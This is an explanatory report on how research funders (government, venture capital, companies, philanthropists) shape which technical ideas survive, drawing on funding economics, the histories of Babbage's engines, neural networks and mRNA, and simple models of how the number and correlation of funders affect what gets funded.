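# Do promising technical ideas die for lack of funding? How funders shape technology and AI safety research

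## The claim and what would count as an idea dying

Research funding pays for scientific and technical work before the work can pay for itself, if it ever does. Applicants usually outnumber grants by a wide margin. The US National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds much of American university science, accepts roughly one application in five, according to Social Science Space's *A Promising Early Career Researcher Details the Harms From Battering the NSF* (2026). People have long complained that promising technical ideas die for lack of money. A stronger version of the complaint is that they die because a few people control the money. People make this complaint about university science, start-ups and AI safety research.

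Four kinds of funder matter here. Government agencies spend tax money, mostly through grants, and often ask panels of other scientists to judge the applications. Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies with their investors' money and must return it with a profit within about ten years. Company laboratories spend a firm's own revenue on research the firm hopes to use. Philanthropists, whether rich individuals or the foundations they set up, give money without expecting it back. "Funding structure" means who holds the money in a field, how many funders there are, how they choose what to fund and on what terms they pay.

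AI safety research is meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their developers did not intend. Some of it is experimental. For example, interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained model, and others run evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it behaves. Other work is closer to mathematics, such as agent foundations, the study of how an ideal goal-directed agent would reason and behave.

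### Three complaints in one

*The Permanent Underclass Narrative Gets It Backwards*, a recent essay from The Long Horizon on who gets to develop ideas in an economy shaped by AI, makes a very strong version of the claim. In the essay, an idea has to pass through four stages: somebody generates it, somebody listens, somebody provides resources, and others adopt it. If 95% of people never generated ideas because they had learned that theirs don't count, and gatekeepers ignored 95% of the ideas that did appear, society would be sampling 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of the possible pool.

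The two 95% figures are assumptions, and the result also depends on how well the gatekeepers choose, which the arithmetic leaves out. Suppose 1,000 of a million possible ideas are excellent and the gatekeepers let 2,500 ideas through. If they chose at random, they would catch two or three of the excellent ones. Even gatekeepers who passed excellent ideas at 200 times the average rate would catch only 500 of them and lose the other half. So the essay's conclusion that some of the best ideas are lost is plausible, but the 0.25% figure is almost no help in estimating how many.

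The complaint also runs together three claims that call for different remedies.

Shortage means there is too little money to fund every good proposal. A field could have a shortage even if it had dozens of independent funders with excellent judgment.

Filtering means that too few people decide which ideas get funded. An idea can fail even when money is plentiful, because every funder it reaches has similar training, advisers or tastes and refuses it for the same reason. The Long Horizon supports this version of the claim with figures on concentration. The best-funded 1% of researchers raised their share of project grants from the US National Institutes of Health from 8.3% in 1995 to 10.8% in 2019, and six American technology centres raised their share of patents from 11.3% in the late 1970s to 34.2% in the late 2010s. These figures show who receives money and where inventors live, but not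 how many people make the funding decisions. A single agency could make all the decisions and still spread its grants very evenly.

Steering means that researchers change their proposals to suit funders. It is the hardest of the three to see because researchers drop the idea before applying, so no funder has to refuse it. In 2025 the National Science Foundation terminated many projects over words such as "women", "bias" and "stereotype", according to a researcher's account in Social Science Space. The researcher lost two projects, including one on how short videos could support parents facing extreme weather. Anyone drafting a new application has a reason to avoid those words, and perhaps the subject.

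There is firmer evidence that finance changes the content of research inside companies. *Financing Innovation* (Kerr and Nanda, 2014), a review of the economics literature, describes Shai Bernstein's work on firms that had filed to go public. Some withdrew when the stock market happened to fall, which let Bernstein separate the effect of going public from the kind of firm that does it. Going public did not change the rate of innovation, but it cut novelty, as measured by patent citations, by 40%. Part of the drop came from productive scientists leaving, and the rest came from those who stayed but shifted to a different type of work.

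### What happens to an unfunded idea

When a funder refuses a project, the idea behind it may survive. The originator may continue with other money, perhaps more slowly or in a reduced form. If the originator abandons the idea, someone else may later revive or rediscover it, or nobody may ever take it up. Strictly, the idea dies only in the last case. Delay still loses whatever the idea would have been worth in the missing years, which can be a great deal. In safety research, a long enough delay may amount to losing the idea, if the answer arrives after the systems it was meant for.

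The work of Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English scientist, is a clear case of delay, though no funder was involved. Many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again, according to the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*.

During the Great Depression, a severe loss of finance did lasting harm to innovation in some places while technology as a whole kept advancing. Bank lending was mostly local then, and Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas compared American firms in counties where many banks failed with firms in counties where few did. Kerr and Nanda report that innovation in the first group slowed and shifted from radical projects to incremental ones. The firms recovered quickly, but later inventors cited their 1930s patents less often through 2008. The damage was limited to capital-intensive industries in the worst-hit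 counties, and by one estimate the 1930s were still the most innovative decade of the century. We can't tell from patent counts whether a particular radical project in a county with failed banks died or reappeared later somewhere else.

To test the claim, this report defines a missed good idea as one that would have proved valuable but that every funder it reached refused. This definition depends on a counterfactual, namely what would have happened if a funder had accepted the idea.

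### Why economists expect a shortage

The standard argument that markets underfund research dates from two papers, Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Both economists had ties to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close links to the military.

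Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free. A patent helps only partly. If tests show that a certain metal resists heat, a patent may let the discoverer charge those who use the metal, but it is unlikely to let him charge another inventor whom the result prompts to examine related metals. Economists call such benefits to outsiders spillovers. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) explains that spillovers raise society's return on research without raising the return to the firm that paid for it.

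Basic research suffers most, because it is used mainly as an input to other people's research. Nelson added in a 1959 paper that a firm with many product lines has a better chance of using an unexpected finding, which helps explain why the companies that funded basic science tended to be diversified.

Uncertainty adds to the problem. Investors who dislike risk will pass over projects with good average returns, but full insurance against failure would weaken the inventor's incentive to succeed. Arrow called this the "moral factor"; it is now usually called moral hazard. A large corporation can partly avoid the problem by running many small projects and acting as its own insurer. The inventor may also know more about the project than the funder does. Kerr and Nanda give this as a separate reason why research is hard to finance, and add that often the only way to learn whether an approach works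 is to invest in it.

Suppose, for example, that a laboratory needs $10 million to develop a new material and has a one in ten chance of success. If the material would be worth $200 million to everyone who used it, the expected benefit to society is $20 million, twice the cost. But if patents let an investor collect only a quarter of that value, success would bring the investor $50 million, and the expected income is $5 million, half the cost. The investor is right to refuse, even though everyone else loses as a result. A grant covering a little more than half the cost would make the project worth the investor's money.

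Suppose a stronger patent would let the investor collect $120 million. Expected income rises to $12 million, and the project is worth backing. Then a second laboratory submits a proposal that looks identical to the investor but has only a 2% chance of success. The average chance is 6%, so the expected income from either proposal is $7.2 million, and the investor turns both away. The good idea fails for lack of evidence. A cheap test that separated the two proposals might get the good one funded, whereas a bigger fund would not help.

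Markets can also overspend on research, as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) explains. A firm may redesign a whole product for a slight improvement that wins over a rival's customers, or several firms may race for the same patent when society gains little from having the invention a few months sooner. The council concluded that underinvestment was still more likely overall. But even when total spending is generous, the money can go to a few similar projects and leave other ideas with none.

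Arrow inferred that government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, would have to finance research. He also saw that this raised a new problem of who should choose which research to fund. His colleague Charles Hitch had argued that governments are biased against risky inventions and centralise too much. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Hitch described how the American military bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense and flew them against each other. Later the Air Force chose among drawings and usually reimbursed the cost of preparing them. Companies made optimistic promises and the Air Force tended to favour the more optimistic ones, so a remedy for shortage also led to filtering and steering.

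Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, stood by most of what he had written at RAND but made one large correction. He and Arrow had treated uncertainty as though people could attach odds to the outcomes. In many of the cases he later studied, nobody had imagined the path the technology took. Progress came from many competing efforts, based on different judgments of what was promising, and the winners emerged afterwards. If that is right, the number of separate attempts matters as well as the total budget. Arrow had already suggested something similar, starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the weaker ones as information came in.

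### Why dead ideas are hard to count

An idea that died early usually left little behind, perhaps a rejected application in a private file, perhaps nothing. In the best-known cases, an inventor was refused funding, persisted and succeeded. These cases prove that funders make mistakes, but they cannot show how often such mistakes end an idea, because all of these ideas survived. Judging a whole group by its surviving members is an error called survivorship bias.

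Survivorship bias distorts the picture in both directions. Somebody who collects stories of refused ideas that were later rescued will overrate refused ideas, since nobody writes about the thousands that deserved refusal, while somebody who looks only at funded successes will overrate the funders. The Long Horizon makes this second point about gatekeepers, who trust the selection system partly because it selected them, and concedes that the ideas nobody heard cannot be examined. A fair test needs a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, such as a funder's complete record of applicants.

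Åstebro (2003), in *The return to independent invention*, used a sample closer to that standard. Of its 1,091 inventions, only 7–9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, while six returned more than 1,400%. The average return across the whole set was 11.4%, below the long-run return on early-stage venture capital. A sceptical funder who refused all of these inventors would nearly always have been right, but would have missed the six inventions with very high returns.

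### The case that little is lost

Those figures support the simplest reply to the claim, that most refused ideas are bad. A more interesting one is that good ideas rarely depend on one person. According to Brian Potter, whose account (Roughly) Daily (2025) reprinted in part, Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with a telephone in 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray arrived with his own. If Bell had run out of money, Gray's telephone would still have existed. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, which found that two or more teams had developed almost every one at nearly the same time.

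The sociologist Robert Merton turned this pattern into a theory in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He argued that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are looking at the problem. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 examples of multiple discovery in 1922. Merton went further, proposing that all discoveries are multiple in principle, and that where only one discoverer is on record, the others stopped when they heard the news.

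A list of examples cannot establish a rate, though, and the measured rates of independent discovery are low. *How common is independent discovery?*, by Matt Clancy, collects several. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which implies about 2.5% over a project's whole life. In structural biology, where researchers deposit protein structures in a shared database before publication, more than one team had independently worked out the same structure in 2.9% of cases.

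Clancy then asked what such rates imply for an idea that its discoverer drops. If the chance that somebody else publishes it in a given year is *p*, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. At 2–3% a year, that is 54–67%, so by this rough estimate an ordinary dropped idea is more likely than not to stay lost for two decades. Ideas that look important attract far more people, and at 10% a year the chance of staying lost falls to 12%. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, and nobody knows whether it does. But the isolation of Soviet from American mathematics also suggests that ideas can stay out of researchers' reach for decades. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

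Merton's argument therefore holds up best for ideas whose value is obvious in advance. Clancy argues that the fragile ideas are those that turn out to be important but did not look important at first, and these are presumably also the easiest for a funder to refuse. Rediscovery can also save an idea from one inventor's bad luck, but it may not help if every inventor depends on the same funder. If Bell and Gray had both needed money from a sponsor who thought telephones foolish, having two inventors would not have helped.

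The remaining objection is that a field may be short of capable people or ways to judge proposals, rather than money. A field with few people able to do the work can absorb a doubled budget by paying the same people more or by backing weaker projects. If nobody can yet tell a good proposal from a bad one, as with the two laboratories above, funders may hold back money they would like to spend. In either case, we would expect the next project in line to achieve less than those already funded, whereas if money were the constraint, it should do about as well. A funder's records of the applicants it narrowly refused can help show which explanation is right.

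## What happened when Babbage's engines, neural networks and mRNA lost funding

Historians of older technologies seldom have a list of the proposals a funder narrowly rejected, so they follow one idea at a time through letters, account books and the memories of people who were there. Charles Babbage's calculating engines, neural networks and messenger RNA often come up in arguments that funders kill good work. All three lost funding at some point, and later work proved them sound.

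### Babbage's engines

In the 1820s sailors, astronomers and insurers relied on printed mathematical tables that were calculated and typeset by hand and full of mistakes. Babbage, an English mathematician, designed a machine to do both jobs. His Difference Engine used a method that reduces many calculations to addition. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences always grow by 2. So the next difference is 9 and the next square is 16 + 9 = 25, with no multiplication. The same method works for any polynomial if the machine has enough columns of wheels.

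The British government agreed to help fund Babbage's Difference Engine in 1823. Nicolas's *Statement Relative to the Difference Engine*, which draws on Babbage's own papers, gives Babbage's side of the story. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, said that governments generally left inventions to the market, since sales would reward a good one. He made an exception because nobody could build this machine for profit and better tables would help ships. Arrow made much the same case for public funding in 1962.

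Babbage asked for £1,500 to start. He expected to finish within three years for £3,000 to £5,000, and to pay the rest himself. Nobody took minutes, and it was unclear until 1830 whether the government had commissioned a machine or only helped an enthusiast.

*Analysis of Expenditure on Difference Engine No. 1*, Roberts's study of the surviving accounts, finds that the Treasury had spent £15,288 on engineering and £2,190 on buildings for Babbage's engine by 1834. A steam locomotive built in 1831 cost £784, according to Swade's *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*. The government got about 12,000 of the engine's 25,000 parts and one small working section, which was the first known automatic calculator.

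Work stopped for good in March 1833, though no minister had refused funding. Babbage's engineer, Joseph Clement, made the parts and billed for them about every six months. Unpaid engineers and then Treasury auditors checked the bills, and Babbage advanced some of the money in the meantime. Roberts finds that Clement still carried most of the cost, and suggests that the slow audits may have been the main cause of his later quarrel with Babbage. They also argued over compensation for moving Clement's workshop closer to Babbage's house. When Babbage said he would no longer pay in advance, Clement dismissed his workmen.

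The project then sat idle for nine years while ministers put off a decision. The Computer History Museum's *Robert Peel (Prime Minister)* counts eight changes of government over the two decades of the affair. Meanwhile, in 1834, Babbage conceived the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose machine that would take its instructions from punched cards. The design had separate parts for storing numbers and for working on them, as modern computers do. In 1836 he told the Chancellor that the new design completely superseded the old one, and that finishing the Difference Engine would probably cost more than building a simpler replacement. He added that he was not asking for money for either. This gave the Chancellor very little reason to keep funding the half-built engine.

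In 1842 Robert Peel, by then prime minister, consulted two astronomers. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, called the engine useless. According to the Computer History Museum's *George Biddell Airy*, Airy's case was reasoned but considered only making tables, not what else such machines might do. Roberts calls the reply from the other adviser, John Herschel, non-committal, while the Computer History Museum describes an elaborately supportive petition. Finishing the machine might have cost another £16,000. Peel ended the project that November, and Babbage came to protest, argued with him and stormed out.

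Victorian engineering was probably precise enough to make the engine's parts, although many histories blamed it. Swade and colleagues at London's Science Museum tested this by building Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler design that Babbage drew in the late 1840s and offered unsuccessfully to the government in 1852. They measured Clement's surviving parts, found that he had repeated dimensions to within two thousandths of an inch, and kept to a precision he could have matched. The machine completed its first full calculation correctly in November 1991. The work cost just under £300,000, and the museum added the printer in 2002.

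The builders had to correct the drawings, including a carry mechanism that could not have worked as drawn, and they made the repeated parts with modern tools. Still, the reconstruction all but rules out precision as the obstacle. It can't show what the job would have cost in 1842, or whether Babbage would have stopped redesigning long enough to finish it. The amount of money seems to have mattered less than how the Treasury paid it, and Babbage's conduct then made a rescue unlikely.

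Later difference engines give some evidence of what the government lost when it stopped funding Babbage's. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son who had read about Babbage's machine, completed a rougher one in 1843 and then two more in metal. The British government paid for the last of these, and the statistician William Farr used it for a life table in 1859, according to History of Information's *Having Refused to Support Babbage*. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Brief History*, it needed constant care and never produced the hoped-for savings, and both Scheutzes died bankrupt. Airy seems to have been roughly right about the market for tables.

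The Analytical Engine was the more serious loss, but it hardly fits the definition of a missed good idea, because Babbage never formally asked the government to pay for it. Swade writes that the fate of the first engine had demoralised Babbage, and that he made no serious attempt to build the new one in full. About a century later, the pioneers of electronic computing reinvented many of its principles, largely without knowing of his work. No one knows how much of that delay to blame on Peel. A finished Difference Engine might have given Babbage the standing to ask for more money, or it might only have produced, at great expense, tables that few people needed.

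### Neural networks

A neural network consists of many simple connected units. It learns from examples through training, which adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives the right outputs. Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, developed an early version called the perceptron in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. The main rival approach was symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

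In the popular story, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended neural network research with a book. *Perceptrons* (1969) set out what networks with one layer of adjustable connections could not do. The usual example is "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. A single unit switches on if the sum of its weighted inputs reaches a threshold. The threshold must be above zero, so that the unit stays off when there is no input, and each input alone must be enough to reach it. Both inputs together then exceed the threshold, and the unit switches on when it should stay off. An extra layer of units solves the problem, but nobody in the field then had a good way of training one. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the abrupt end of mainstream perceptron research to the book's publication.

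The dates don't fit this story very well. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that much of the field had left before the book appeared. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, and Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had also moved on. Marvin Denicoff, a former official at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to raise more money well before 1969. The office could offer $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it preferred symbolic AI.

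Then the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget required military research to have a direct military use. A colleague at Cornell University blamed the amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's grants, and remembered them as once worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That amount is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's figures, though the two may have had different years in mind. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

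The critics still had some influence. Minsky and Papert began work on their book years before it was published, partly because they thought perceptrons were drawing money and effort away from better research. DARPA's own 1988 study of neural networks repeated the popular account that the agency largely abandoned the subject after their criticism. Olazaran argues that the book settled the controversy because readers took its results about single-layer networks to apply to all neural networks, and the other side was too weak to answer. So the book probably helped keep the field small after other causes had shrunk it.

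The concentration of funding made this worse. By an estimate that Olazaran cites, ARPA supplied about 75% of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974, so a researcher whom ARPA turned down had few other funders to try. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that AI was so exposed to changes of mood in government partly because it depended on a handful of funders.

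The Lighthill report, usually part of the same story, had little to do with neural networks. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI, which he did in two months. In the published volume, *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he criticised work on general-purpose robots, which he thought had achieved little. He classed computer models of neural nets as research on the brain and nervous system, which he supported.

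The survey was also not entirely independent. Haigh writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, and Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered the report at the start. Michie argued for more funding in a reply, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). British AI research suffered for almost a decade, but the field kept growing elsewhere. Membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

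A few researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Geoffrey Hinton in Britain. Much of the work moved towards neuroscience and psychology, where different reviewers presumably judged it.

The history of back-propagation is the clearest sign that years of scarce funding slowed neural network research. Back-propagation made it practical to train networks with several layers. It works backwards from the error in the output to find how much each connection contributed, then changes every connection slightly to reduce the error. Paul Werbos described the method in 1974, but few people noticed until David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version in 1986. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* quotes the view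 that neural networks fell from favour mainly because nobody could train the multilayer kind. If so, the solution went largely unnoticed for twelve years, and a larger field would probably have found it sooner.

Funding for neural networks returned after 1986, though cautiously. By one count in Olazaran, the research community grew from 200 people to 1,200 in about two years. DARPA's study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years (about $49 million a year), but the agency approved $33 million over 28 months (about $14 million a year).

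Interest faded again in the 1990s, when other learning methods often did as well with less trouble. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a small programme under Hinton, who had moved to Toronto in 1987. It cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and was useful in large part because it brought together scattered researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a practical way to train deeper networks. In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

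Their network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and trained on two graphics cards made for video games, none of which a grant could have bought in 1969. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that he was unsure what Rosenblatt could have done with more money, because the hardware did not exist. Part of the difficulty, according to a reader's comment under *The perceptron controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is that a network built directly in hardware needs a great deal of silicon at once, whereas an ordinary computer reuses one small processor. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this dependence on available machines the "hardware lottery".

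Those obstacles were already easing when CIFAR began its funding. Graphics cards became much easier to program for research around 2007, and the ImageNet collection appeared in 2009. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland were already winning image-recognition contests in 2011 with similar networks on graphics cards. So the breakthrough would probably have come without CIFAR, perhaps a year or two later and in another country. The Canadian money still looks like a bargain, since it helped keep a group of experts together until the data and processors were available.

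### Messenger RNA

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. If doctors could inject mRNA made in a laboratory, the patient's cells would produce the vaccine or drug. Researchers in Wisconsin got mouse muscle to make proteins from injected mRNA in 1990. But synthetic mRNA broke down easily, and it set off inflammation that could be dangerous.

Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, joined the University of Pennsylvania in 1989 and applied repeatedly for grants to turn mRNA into treatments. Reviewers kept turning her down, perhaps partly because the idea was new, though it was reasonable to object that mRNA was fragile and could cause inflammation. The university expected its researchers to win grants, and it treated the refusals as evidence about her as well as her idea. In 1995 it took her off the path to a professorship, and she accepted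 a lower post to stay.

Karikó kept going by working with people who had funding. Colleagues in cardiology and later in neurosurgery gave her a place to work, and in the late 1990s she met Drew Weissman, an immunologist with government funding for HIV research. In 2005 they reported a way to avoid the inflammation. When they replaced uridine, one of RNA's four building blocks, with a slightly altered version called pseudouridine, the immune system largely stopped reacting to the RNA. *Nature* rejected the paper, and few people paid attention when *Immunity* published it.

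Company money arrived within a few years. BioNTech started in Germany in 2008 and Moderna in the United States in 2010. In 2013 AstraZeneca paid Moderna $240 million up front for rights to future drugs, and DARPA awarded the company up to $25 million. Karikó left the University of Pennsylvania for BioNTech the same year. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani and colleagues, 2023) reports $337 million of American government spending before the pandemic and $31.9 billion in all, most of it spent on buying doses. Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023.

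We have a rough idea of how mRNA vaccines would have performed without their discovery, because the German company CureVac made one with unmodified mRNA. It was 48% effective, while the BioNTech and Moderna vaccines, which both used a close relative of pseudouridine, were more than 90% effective in their main trials. The comparison is imperfect because CureVac used a smaller dose and faced newer variants of the virus. But CureVac's dose was smaller partly because of side effects, so the chemistry that reviewers had declined to support probably mattered a good deal.

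It is harder to say how long the refusals delayed mRNA vaccines. With grants in the early 1990s, Karikó might have solved the inflammation problem several years before 2005. But a vaccine also needed a way to get mRNA into cells. Other researchers developed tiny fat particles that could do this, largely for a different kind of RNA drug, and regulators first approved one of those drugs in 2018. An earlier discovery at Pennsylvania might have gone unused until the particles were ready, or it might have drawn more people to work on delivery and sped that up too.

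### Ample money, and the length of the delays

Japan's Fifth Generation project had substantial funding but fell far short of its goals. The trade ministry launched the ten-year programme in 1981 with a planned budget of $850 million, according to Olazaran, though it eventually spent only about half of that. The project aimed to build a new kind of computer that would reason by logic and understand ordinary language. The planners put most of the money into one approach, a branch of symbolic AI. By 1992 the researchers had working prototypes, but cheaper commercial machines had overtaken their special hardware. American and British officials had responded to the project with large programmes of their own. A later column in Communications of the ACM describes a government-funded bubble whose collapse began a two-decade slump in AI. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a history of the American programme,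 suggests that many of that programme's goals were premature.

About 46 years passed between the end of funding at the Stanford Research Institute and the ImageNet result, and 25 between Karikó's demotion and the first mRNA vaccines. These figures are upper limits on the delay funders caused, because for much of that time the ideas also lacked the processors, data or delivery method they needed. Funders probably delayed each idea by years, and possibly delayed neural networks by a decade or more. Delays of that length are serious, particularly for a vaccine.

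Because of survivorship bias, we can't use such histories to estimate how often funders reject ideas that would have worked, and nobody has written the history of the other projects the same officials turned down. Denicoff had heard from many researchers who were sure they needed only one more year and another million dollars. Most of them were presumably wrong, but in 1966 it would have been hard to distinguish Rosenblatt from the rest.

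## How the number of funders changes which ideas get through

A funder with many confident applicants will refuse some good ideas. How much that matters depends partly on whether they can apply elsewhere. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz built a simple model of this problem to compare central planning with free markets, but it applies equally well to research funders.

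### One approval or two

Suppose each judge independently approves an idea with probability *f*. If the idea needs approval from two judges, it passes with probability *f*². Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a hierarchy, because a proposal moves up through levels and can be stopped at any of them. If one approval is enough, the idea fails only when both judges refuse, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)². They call this a polyarchy. When *f* is one half, a quarter of ideas get through the hierarchy and three quarters get through the polyarchy, although the judges are equally strict in both. With *n* independent funders, any of whom can approve the idea, it passes with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

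Suppose that 100 ideas out of 1,000 are good, and that a funder accepts a good idea with probability 0.30 and a bad one with probability 0.05. On average, a single funder backs 30 good ideas and 45 bad ones. Five independent funders together back about 83 good ideas and 204 bad ones. Far more good ideas get funded, but the field pays for almost four times as many ideas overall, and the share that are good falls from 40% to 29%.

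Each extra funder adds less than the one before, because it looks at ideas that others have already refused. The first funder makes 2.5 grants for every good idea it finds. The fifth funds about 7 more good ideas and 37 more bad ones, which is roughly six grants for each good idea. So the fifth funder is worth having if a good idea is worth more than six times the cost of a grant.

*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) reports the first large test of the model, on 609 mutual funds that made more than 150,000 decisions to buy shares. Funds whose managers could each buy alone added about 26 stocks a quarter, compared with 16 at funds whose managers had to agree. Funds where managers could buy alone also missed fewer good stocks and bought more bad ones, as the model predicts. Few funds changed their rules, so Csaszar could not compare the same fund under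 both. But the rules made no difference to errors in selling, which managers described as nearly automatic. This suggests that the differences in buying came from how the managers made decisions.

A research project that simply fails costs only its grant, but a refused idea may have been worth hundreds of grants, as Karikó's was. For a mutual fund, by contrast, missing a stock that would have gained a dollar is as bad as buying one that loses a dollar. The larger potential loss from refusing a research idea is a good reason to want more funders than the share of successful grants alone would suggest.

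### Funders who think alike

The formula holds only if funders make mistakes independently, and funders with similar training or advisers don't. In the extreme case, where the five funders always agree, they back the same 30 good ideas that one would.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extended the model to cover the cases in between. Each judge gives an idea a score of √ρ × *W* + √(1 − ρ) × *ε* and approves it if the score exceeds a cut-off. *W* is the part of the judgment that all the judges share, such as a common theory of what is promising, and *ε* is the judge's own part. Both are random draws from a standard normal distribution. The correlation ρ runs from 0, where the judges share nothing, to 1, where they share everything. The table applies this formula to the five funders in the example, each of whom still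 accepts 30% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones.

| Correlation between the five funders | Good ideas backed | Bad ideas backed | Share of grants that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 204 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 71 | 174 | 29% |
| 0.6 | 59 | 136 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 44 | 85 | 34% |
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 40% |

When the correlation between funders' judgments is 0.6, five funders find about as many good ideas as two or three independent ones would. At 0.9, they find fewer than two independent funders would. Correlated funders also back fewer bad ideas, which saves money, but they find far fewer good ideas than the 83 expected from five independent funders.

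A correlation of 0.6 is realistic when the judges are language models. Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, computer programs and solutions to mathematical problems, and found average correlations of 0.58 to 0.60 between openly available models from different families. Research funders' decisions could be more or less correlated than that.

Hiring gives some idea of how often separate organisations reject the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 3 million people who applied for jobs at 156 employers, all of which used screening software from one company, pymetrics. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were rejected for all ten. If the software's decisions had been independent and every job equally hard to get, only about one in 6,000 would have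 been. In the paper's simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Bommasani and colleagues then looked at an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejection by every company was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. This gives some reason to hope that separate funders will judge independently, but the economists had designed the applicants to look about equally good, which left the companies little to agree on. Some of the people pymetrics turned down ten times may also have been a poor match for all ten jobs. Correlation does harm when judges share mistakes, and we can't tell from the hiring records which rejections were mistakes.

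*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that some people will fail everywhere. It treats as stronger the objection that a field loses information when everyone relies on one judgment. Kleinberg and Raghavan had already proved a version of this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They showed that organisations can make worse decisions overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each organisation's own method. By the same logic, funders who all follow the best adviser in a field may do worse as a group than funders who follow several slightly weaker ones.

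Funders can also converge on the same researchers without sharing an adviser or an algorithm. Denmark has many funders, and 15 of the largest gave out about €7 billion in nearly 20,000 grants between 2004 and 2016. Yet 20% of Danish researchers received almost 90% of the money. Aagaard, in *Time to break concentration*, attributes part of this to funders who define excellence in similar ways and don't know what the others have decided. Each grant may be reasonable by itself, but the total is more concentrated than any funder intended. Some of those researchers presumably deserved several grants, so the figures don't prove that the funders made the same mistakes, but they do show that having many funders doesn't guarantee variety.

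Applicants make the problem worse when they guess what funders want. Suppose the people behind 40 of the 100 good ideas expect a refusal and never apply, or turn their ideas into something safer. Five independent funders then find 50 good ideas instead of 83. Extra funding wouldn't bring back the 40, and a sixth funder would do so only if its tastes were different and applicants knew it. Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen report in *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* that Danish funding has become more concentrated on particular topics as well as researchers. We would expect this if applicants were chasing the same preferences, but funders could produce the same pattern just by choosing those topics.

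### Splitting a fixed budget

So far the five funders have had almost four times as much money to spend as the single one. If the whole field can afford only 75 grants, splitting the budget among five funders does much less. Each funder picks 15 ideas from those it likes, about 40% of which are good, so the field ends up with about 30 good ideas, or slightly fewer if two funders pick the same one. The number of good ideas with no chance of a grant falls from 70 with one funder to 17 with five, though each of the other 83 has a smaller chance than the ideas the single funder liked had. This is useful protection against a funder with a blind spot, but it doesn't get more good ideas funded in total.

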